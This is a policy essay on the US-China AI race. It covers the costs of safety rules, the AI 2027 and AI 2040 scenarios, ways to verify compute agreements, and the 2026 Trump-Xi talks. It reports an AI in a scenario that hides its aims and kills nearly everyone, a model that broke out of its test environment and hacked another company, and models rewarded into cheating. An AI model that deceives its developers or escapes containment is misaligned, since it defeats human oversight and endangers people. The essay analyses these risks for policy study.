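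The last column converts his figures into time, for an American lead of six months. If the lead comes entirely from having ten times as much compute, and each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, the lead is proportional to the logarithm of the compute advantage. Safety rules that raise training costs by a fraction c would then use up a fraction log₁₀(1 + c) of the lead.

| Increase in training cost | Share of the lead used up | Days out of six months |
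|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.9% | 2 |
| 10% | 4% | 8 |
| 100% | 30% | 55 |

Alexander's estimate of GPT-6's training cost may well be too high. If the model cost $2.5 billion to train, the share spent on the same testing might rise from his 2% to as much as 20%. That would still use up only about two weeks, so the argument can hold even if its numbers are fairly far off.

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist who agrees with most of Alexander's points, thinks this is the wrong way to measure the cost. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), he argues that safety work makes the whole company slower to try new ideas, because other teams have to wait for approvals, answer questions and change plans. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has roughly 2,000 people, or about 2.5% of the staff, but which he thinks slows the company down by much more than that.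 Talented young researchers may also avoid employers with a lot of compliance work, and rules tend to multiply once an office exists to enforce them.

Alexander's 1% already includes some delay, so part of this objection counts the same delay twice. The rest depends on whether rules delay each model once or permanently slow development. If rules made American developers 10% slower, they would lose 3.6 months over three years, more than half of a six-month lead. If rules made them 1% slower, they would lose 11 days. Neither writer has a measurement that could show which figure is right, and the example of Facebook's lawyers is weak evidence for either.

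Alexander thinks China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and have chosen to be fast followers, accepting models one or two years behind while they learn to make chips, and trying to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan answers that DeepSeek's founder does believe in superintelligence, that Chinese officials don't always state their real aims, and that the Party can redirect enormous sums when it sees an opportunity. He seems right that China's disbelief could therefore disappear quickly, and the *Qiushi* essay may be an early sign of this.

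Krishnan thinks that whether safety rules would lose the race depends on how fast AI improves, how hard alignment is, how many companies lead, how much the rules slow them down, and how quickly China catches up. In some possible futures, a little less speed hardly matters. If AI improves itself explosively and China is close behind, every month matters, and losing could be permanent. If AI remains an ordinary technology, he says, losing means becoming like Europe, which isn't so bad. He would judge each rule separately. That is sensible, although a safety mistake would also do the most harm in the futures where losing a month matters most.

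Some safety rules could lengthen America's lead. Rules that make companies guard their model weights against escape also protect the weights from Chinese spies. Tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Alexander thinks that American caution might strengthen Chinese officials who want caution too, and that modest rules now could prevent a panic after an accident, when governments tend to overreact.

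He also complains that many people who fear losing to China over safety rules support selling it chips. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Selling China advanced chips could reduce that ratio to about two. By the logarithmic rule, going from ten to two would use up 70% of the lead, about 80 times as much as a 2% rise in training costs would. The projections cover only newly added compute, so the lead would shrink more gradually than this suggests, but chip sales would still reduce it far more than the rise in training costs.

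A deliberate pause uses up far more of the American lead than testing does. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which is almost a quarter of a six-month lead if Chinese developers carry on as before and the other American companies wait as well. A year's pause would use up the whole lead and leave China ahead, unless Chinese developers rely so heavily on copying that they stall near the point where the Americans stopped. So the United States could probably adopt all the safety rules now under consideration, and pause for perhaps a few months, and still keep its lead whatever China does. It could pause for longer and stay ahead only if China slowed down as well.

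## Scenarios and exercises that play the choice out

There has not yet been a long slowdown to show how rivals would respond, so some researchers write stories about what might happen. Others run tabletop exercises, in which people play officials or company heads dealing with an invented crisis.

Writing a plan out year by year exposes steps that a summary leaves out. If the plan is for the United States and China to agree to slow down, it has to settle who counts the chips, who may refuse a training run, and what happens if one side walks out. An exercise adds people whose job is to make the plan fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave Lawfare an example from 1942. In a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, the officer playing the Americans had their fleet wait to the north and wrecked the Japanese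 fleet. The planners set the result aside because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know and sank four Japanese aircraft carriers in the battle.

The game exposed a flaw in the plan, but it couldn't be used to estimate how likely the Americans were to be waiting. Scenarios about AI have the same limit. Adding detail tends to make a scenario less likely to come true, even though people tend to find it more convincing. If a scenario has 20 steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 12% chance of coming true.

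### The two endings of *AI 2027*

The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, is a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described, one period at a time, what they thought most likely to happen, and then wrote a second, more hopeful ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President Vance.

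In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates AI research in 2027, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system is working against them. A small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the suspect system for fear of losing the lead. The AI hides its aims, makes itself indispensable to the economy and the armed forces, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The president also uses emergency powers to close the advanced projects of the trailing American companies and move most of their computers to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The longer lead gives OpenBrain time to build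 an obedient superintelligence, which the committee ends up controlling.

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on a forced merger that succeeds. This is a fairly strong case for a single national project, because the merger pools compute just when a few extra months matter most. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors never recommended that course. They later described the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and spent a year looking for a way to avoid both.

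### Plan A, step by step

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out the group's recommendation, called Plan A. The scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

In the Plan A scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Without that deal, companies would build superintelligence in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might accept. Its leaders would share some American fears about disruption and loss of control, and since China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The Soviet Union, by contrast, thought the Baruch Plan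 would preserve the American lead. It is harder to explain why an American president would give up the lead, and the scenario mostly assumes that the president is wise enough to do so.

The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They move nearly all of them into data centres that inspectors from both countries can enter. Data centres that serve customers keep customers' conversations private, as they do today. Companies have to publish what they do in the data centres used for research and training, including how they train each model.

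Publication lets outsiders see whether a company is breaking the rules or building a hidden bias into its AI. It also shows every other company how the AI was built, so dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the frontier. Each government regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator.

From the early 2030s both governments raise a shared limit on AI capability. They stop raising it in the middle of the decade, when AI matches the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres, have other companies' AIs watch them, and use enormous numbers of them for alignment research. Around 2040, if that research has succeeded, governments give trusted AIs the power to block actions such as a coup or a nuclear launch, and superintelligence follows. If it hasn't, the pause can continue.

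Even in this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The state pays everyone a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues call the last part of the plan mutually assured compute destruction. Both the United States and China hold kill switches for the data centres built after the deal. In case someone has tampered with the switches, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily seize them, and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, both sides lose the new computers and go back to roughly what they had in 2029. The idea resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both governments agree to it in advance and design it to kill as few people as possible.

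Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms control agreements break down over time. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left. China might also have hidden about 1.5% of its chips, which by the project's estimate could be enough to produce a dangerous AI after more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that nobody could police it.

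The scenario's dates are a weak point. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. By that forecast, there is about an even chance that a deal in 2029 would come after the automation it was meant to prevent. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, expected superintelligence somewhat later, and the scenario follows his forecast.

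### Why its authors don't want a single project

Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare Plan A with four other plans, which they rank by speed.

| Plan | What the United States does | How it treats China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | Tries to stay ahead |
| C | Slows by a few months for safety, within the limits of its lead | Tries to stay ahead |
| B | Slows by somewhat more | Holds China back by export controls, cyberattacks or even missile strikes |
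| A | Develops AI cautiously and in public until 2040 | Makes a deal that each side can check |
| S | Stops developing more advanced AI | Makes a deal to shut it all down |

In the first three, the United States keeps racing to some degree. The AI Futures Project expects the winner to have only a short lead and to be unwilling to use it for safety. It also expects humans to lose control of AI that improves itself at full speed. If they somehow keep control, one person or a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligences for some months, and nobody could stop them.

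A national project would make this second danger worse. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that even several frontier companies are "a monopoly waiting to happen" if all are in one country, because the government could nationalise them and one man would then control all the AI. So he wants frontier companies in several countries. He also thinks publication would help courts and legislatures, since the Supreme Court can hardly judge whether a president is using AI unconstitutionally without knowing how the AI was trained. Hadshar and Davidson had similar fears about a Western project, but they were willing to leave all the companies in the West.

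Plan A gives more countries access to AI than authority over it. The United States and China set the limit on capability, and Alexander describes the other countries as observers that sort of vote but don't really. India would get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but no veto over what its own companies may train. That is probably better for India than an American monopoly, though it leaves the United States and China with a great deal of power.

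The case against an international project is also less developed than the case against a national one. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists a "CERN for AI", with every other project held well behind it, among the plans that might compete with Plan A. The group says nobody has yet worked out any of these alternatives in comparable detail. MacAskill's project, for example, hasn't been developed enough to show whether it would hold up as Plan A has.

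A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out another gap, which is that the US government never takes over the companies. The reader argued that the simplest promise would win an election about AI, and that seizing unpopular companies is simpler than negotiating with China. The reader also argued that a government would have no reason to make the deal unless it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous, and that a government that believed this wouldn't leave it in private hands. The first of these last two claims is convincing. The second is less so, since governments leave nuclear power stations in private hands and inspect them, but the campaigns for nationalisation in 2026 suggest that a government takeover deserved its own branch.

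Plan A also tests the premise that AI development needs profit. Companies in the scenario still sell AI, but they can't keep better methods to themselves, and dozens of them sell similar products, which benefits customers but lowers profit margins. Investors who paid for a lead over competitors might stop investing, although rapid economic growth could make even thin margins attractive. The project lists modelling the industry's profits and valuations under each plan as future work.

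### Who decides, and who moves first

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, welcomes the plan's openness about how AIs are trained but argues that the deal is incomplete, because it details how governments would see what compute is used for but has no real procedure for deciding what to allow. Suppose American experts think the next increase in capability is safe and Chinese experts don't. If either side can refuse, development could stall for years. If neither can, the more worried side has to accept a risk it thinks is intolerable or break the deal. Any shared project would have the same problem, but projects like Intelsat at least began with voting rules.

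In the scenario, almost nothing important happens in the United States until China agrees. Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about this order. He told Lawfare that it might have been a mistake, because voters want regulation whatever China does, and a working American system would make an agreement easier to reach. He partly credits the change to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thinks that Plan A reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. Like Gwern, he thinks that China largely follows American developers, according to Rodriguez and Cox, which is another reason to regulate at home first. The published scenario still starts from the claim that China would race regardless, in order to persuade officials who believe it.

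### What happens to the computers if the deal collapses

Tom Davidson objects that Plan A piles up what he calls dry tinder. The deal holds back algorithms while the world keeps building data centres. By his reading of the project's figures, there would be about 100 times as much AI compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the deal then failed, a race to superintelligence would go far faster than the one it had prevented. Published but forbidden algorithms would add to the danger, since a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once.

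The speedup depends on how much research relies on compute, and estimates differ. Kokotajlo suggested in his interview that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast. Davidson uses a factor of five, and the AI Futures Project's best guess, given in its list of further work, is six. The table applies each factor to a race that would have taken a year with 2030 compute.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Length of the race in 2033 | Length of the race in 2040 |
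|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 41 days | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 times as fast | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 times as fast | 10 days | 7 hours |

The shortest of these times can't be right, because some experiments take days however many chips are available. But even 41 days would leave little time to detect cheating and respond. A collapse is also plausible, since Plan A puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040 at around 50%.

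Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to deal with this, but Davidson doubts that a government would go through with it. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would weaken the deal. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres, knowing that the United States would then destroy China's. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by the mid-2030s would make up much of the economy.

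Destroying the new data centres would hurt China especially badly. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Without the new data centres, their shares would return to roughly what they were before the deal, 8% and 80%, leaving China with a tenth as much compute as the United States instead of more than half. China might go through with it anyway if its leaders were convinced that a rapid race would end in disaster for everyone, but leaders change, and a few days of hesitation could be too long. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck the world economy.

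Kokotajlo replied to Lawfare that the switches are a fail-safe. Without them, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres and start a world war, so an easier way to destroy computers is an improvement even if it doesn't always work. This answers the worry about war well, but only partly answers Davidson, who fears that nobody would use the switches.

The project accepts that a version of Plan A which limits compute and lets algorithms advance would be worth writing out and might be easier to enforce. It chose to limit algorithms and let compute grow because very large models that reason in readable language are probably easier to supervise than small, efficient ones that don't. Algorithms, unlike a hundred thousand chips, can also leak to a secret project. Davidson sympathises with the plan as a whole but leans towards limiting compute first, though he isn't sure.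 He also worries that if the deal collapsed after China had caught up, China could win the race that followed.

### Other ways of dividing up the future

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, compared four paths. In the first, a US national project races to advanced AI and then tries to control its development everywhere. In the second, governments regulate AI lightly, much as they do today. In the third, countries use sabotage and the threat of it to slow each other down. The institute thinks all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It prefers the fourth, which is to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work around the world, and then halt that work.

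That is close to Plan S, and the two groups mostly agree about the dangers of a race but disagree about time. The AI Futures Project expects an agreement to decay, so it wants to use expert-level AI to do as much safety research as possible before then. An advocate of a halt can answer that millions of expert-level AIs are already too dangerous to put to work. Neither side can use the history of arms control to prove the other wrong, because no treaty has ever banned something so profitable.

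RAND took a less committed approach in July 2025, with eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and in who gains from it. It chose them for the size of their effects and accepted that they might be unlikely. geopolitic.ro (2025) reproduces RAND's description of three:

| Scenario | How AGI develops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | Centralised | The United States gains power, and others trail behind |
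| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | US rivals gain power, above all China |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors, until they stop | The world halts AGI development after a large AI malfunction |

In the first two scenarios, centralisation looks good for the United States, which is nearly the opposite of Kokotajlo's conclusion. Much of the difference arises because RAND's scenarios are about the balance of power between countries, so a strong American position counts as American success, while Kokotajlo asks who would control the AI inside the winning country. The New '90s could be very bad for Americans if one person controlled the AI.

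In April 2026 two other RAND researchers recommended preparing for several outcomes at once. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous because countries expect whichever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It says the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

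This advice is useful whether or not China agrees to anything. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to panic, which in the game models means a smaller payoff from racing. But the advice does little about the risk of an AI escaping its developers' control, because the pace of development stays the same, so it suits people who worry more about war than about that risk.

### When people play the parts

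RAND also runs exercises about the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one called Two Moonshots. Participants act as senior advisers to the US president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then they hear that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants direct government support.

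Participants' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI or obstructing China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues' summary describes the groups' reasoning but not their sizes, so it doesn't show how often players chose a race or a deal.

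Many ideas for helping American developers were much less drastic than a merger. Participants often proposed investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check claims about AGI quickly, because their advice depended on China's timetable and the company's announcement, and they couldn't verify either. A government in that position could easily repeat the mistake of 1942 and race a rival that wasn't competing.

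Two Moonshots can't show whether China would race regardless, because the organisers assumed that it would. The participants were all advising Washington, and nobody decided how Beijing would respond to an offer. Testing that assumption would require a team playing China that was free to choose whether to race, preferably including people who know how the Party makes decisions.

A role-playing game called Intelligence Rising comes closer. Its players lead rival governments and AI companies, and develop AI over several simulated years. In a 2024 review of 43 games, its organisers reported that international agreements kept emerging, along with doubts about whether they would hold. Races made the simulated world less stable, and thefts of AI and sudden crises often changed who was ahead. These are the organisers' impressions, and the players weren't a sample of real leaders. Still, if players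 who can win by racing keep trying to make agreements, it is a little harder to believe that real rivals never would.

### Which assumptions drive the differences

In several of these stories, governments restrain AI only after something frightening happens. A malfunction leads to the halt in The Corked Bottle, evidence of a treacherous AI leads to the slowdown in *AI 2027*, and a series of alarming incidents comes before the deal in Plan A. After a real incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered that of Plan D, racing at full speed, from 30% to 20%. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. These numbers are personal judgements, and writing the scenario doesn't make them more reliable.

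Agreement between scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people wrote some of them. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* also wrote *AI 2040*, and the fifth, Alexander, contributed to it. RAND's work is more independent. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop it. Most supporters of Plan A and many supporters of a national project could accept that, but the two groups would disagree about whether an American lead makes the world more stable.

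The disagreement about a single project is largely about how hard alignment will be and whether the people in charge can be trusted. If alignment needs only a few extra months and the project's leaders are trustworthy, the merger in *AI 2027* looks attractive. If alignment needs ten years, no plausible American lead is long enough, and the United States needs an agreement with China however many projects it has. If alignment is easy, the AI itself is less dangerous but its owners could still misuse it, which favours spreading AI among several companies and countries.

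All of these plans also assume that AI keeps improving quickly. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. In a winter, a national project would spend a lot of money on slightly better chatbots, and there would be no good reason to move data centres to Mongolia. Alexander accepts this about Plan A, and says that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything and none of it matters much. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would lose the least then, because defences against cyberattacks and a sturdier electricity supply are worth having anyway.

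## Rules and agreements as a third option

Companies and countries could keep their separate projects but all obey the same limits. If this can work, nobody has to choose between one project and a race, and Altman could have the regulator he says he prefers. The arrangement is more modest than Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's off switch, but like them it depends on governments being able to tell whether a rival is complying. Researchers have studied how outsiders could detect a breach, and since September 2026 governments and companies have given some indication of what they are willing to sign.

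### How outsiders could detect a breach

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a country that trains forbidden AI or hides a data centre. Five, such as satellite images and customs data, don't need the suspected country's permission. The rest need its consent or special features in the chips.

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A register could record each chip's path from the factory to its data centre, but no government keeps a complete one. A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the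 chip is less than 1,000 km away. In 2025, Nvidia built optional software for locating its chips. Neither method would find chips that a country had made in secret, and China has its own chip factories.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment and power lines. The research group Epoch AI already estimates the size of the biggest ones from satellite pictures and building permits. Electricity use provides another check. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, so 100,000 of them use as much power as more than 100,000 American homes. Both methods can be used now, but they only show how much computing a site could do, and a data centre serving chatbots looks much like one training a forbidden model.

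Inspectors would need records to learn what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check those records in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Every so often, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the code and copies of the half-trained model. An inspector picks chips at random, asks which run their fingerprints came from, and repeats a short stretch of that run to see whether it produces the same weights. If a developer is cheating with 1% of the registered chips, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one of those.

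Nobody has yet done this between governments that distrust each other. Neither side would hand over its training code, so the check would have to run on a sealed computer that both trusted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people. It warns that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

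Inspections could start before the devices are in use. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. They could check what left the factory without learning much about how the missiles worked. Inspecting AI development would be harder, because anyone who can read a company's training records can also learn its methods. Companies can accept this risk more easily than rival governments can. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the outside evaluators Amodei promised to admit will come from several organisations and track figures such as how the company divides its compute.

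Whistleblowers need no new technology either, only legal protection and somewhere safe to go. If each of 500 people in a secret project had a 0.5% chance per year of exposing it, there would be a 92% chance of exposure within a year. But the Soviet Union hid the size of its bioweapons programme for about 14 years, despite tens of thousands of staff, so the chance per person can be far lower than 0.5%. Fewer people would also know about a project if AI did most of the research.

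### How large a hidden project could be

The table shows how long a hidden project would need for a single training run, assuming H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Hidden chips | Power with cooling | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | 1 month |

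Intelligence services would probably find the largest of these projects. They could easily miss the smallest, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse, and might miss the middle one if it were inside a factory that already used a lot of electricity.

Training runs are only part of the work, though, and most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A hidden project that had to discover its own methods would therefore need several times as much compute as the table suggests. A project that had stolen the methods, or could read them in published papers as in Plan A, would need much less.

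### Kaplan's finding and rules based on compute

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put the reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, which no known model had reached at the time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which set safety duties for frontier companies, later used the same number.

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. He attributes this to better algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

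This is a problem for laws that use 10^26 as their only trigger. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said such a threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. MacAskill's draft treaty looks even looser, because most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of the 10^27 operations it allows.

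The finding also makes hidden projects more dangerous. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) applies it to Plan A, which calls for publishing new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors can watch every computer cluster large enough to run them. If much smaller clusters can run them, publication helps the projects that inspectors can't see. One commenter concludes that the pause in Plan A couldn't last as long as the scenario assumes.

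Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, is less alarmed. He points out that "most" allows for the strongest models, such as Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient. A cheat would still need 10^26 to match it. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how quickly a limit would go out of date. If methods kept improving threefold every year, matching Fable 5 two years later would take about 10^25 operations, which a project with 1,000 hidden chips could manage in about ten months. So a limit on compute can probably gain a few years, and whoever writes it has to plan to lower it.

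A stricter limit would last longer. A November 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require supervision of clusters with even slightly more than 16 H100 chips. Kaplan's finding is only a small problem for that plan, but far fewer governments and companies would accept it.

### Measuring something other than the training run

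OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers instead limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each developer would promise not to go below a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. Both better algorithms and more compute lower the loss, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

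Kaplan welcomed the idea but argued that loss alone would be a poor limit because it doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for completing tasks well. 凤凰网 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
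|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pre-training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would be bad at predicting ordinary text but just as good at research. They think the proposal would still be better than nothing, though weaker than other ways to slow development.

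Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that had the same later training, and those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. This is weak evidence, since the strongest model was also the best at noticing tests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because its next large pretraining run is due to start soon.

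A rule could also count all of a company's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do, including the type of work, user, model and chip-hours. The company would then publish the share of its compute used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share is 66% without a limit and 20% with one. With the limit, 51% of the compute is used to serve customers.

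A company under this rule would keep its products and revenue while its research slowed, so it would need much less outside money to survive a long slowdown than if it had to shut its data centres. The rule is therefore more practical than a pause for a company like Anthropic, which has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them.

Dean and Larsen admit that company logs alone couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think extra auditing could bring the error down to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company limited to 20% could secretly use 26%, still far less than 66%.

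Somebody also has to decide what counts as making AI more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They allow exceptions so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety, and so that outsiders keep access to the models and know what the models can do. If auditors find the exceptions too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would first drop those for narrow safety work and product development. That would make cheating harder but also make safety research compete with everything else for the same 20% of compute.

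### What Trump and Xi have agreed

President Trump received President Xi in Washington for three days in late September 2026. The White House then announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel through which the two governments would tell each other about serious incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both but called the first an AI dialogue; "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general. The two statements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. China described the talks as an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

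The agreement commits the governments to talk and to warn each other, but it does not limit what either may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what a report would contain. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) cites analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

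Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Presumably he meant things like an inspectorate with access to American data centres.

The White House promised the next exchange by November. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen, and that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met there on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it.

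Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden made a similar but narrower statement in 2024 about the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi kept the November date in that they discussed AI, but AsiaOne's report doesn't mention a separate session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether officials held the working meeting.

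None of this does much to reduce either country's reasons to race. A warning after an accident could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it wouldn't make either government less afraid of coming second. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

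### Trump's refusal and the bills in Congress

Two days after dining with Xi in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to the "hoaxes" of global warming and Russian interference, and said he would rather not work with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

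Game models don't support that inference very well. In the one by Roussel and colleagues, the country with a long lead risks the least by pausing, because it would probably win anyway. Trump's view makes more sense alongside his post from about ten days earlier, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Hashim and colleagues quote. Someone who thinks the winner takes everything, and that the danger is a hoax, has no reason to slow down, however large the lead.

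His administration has nevertheless begun to study the danger. In October the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI's risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, to set up ways to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). So far, these steps require nothing of the companies.

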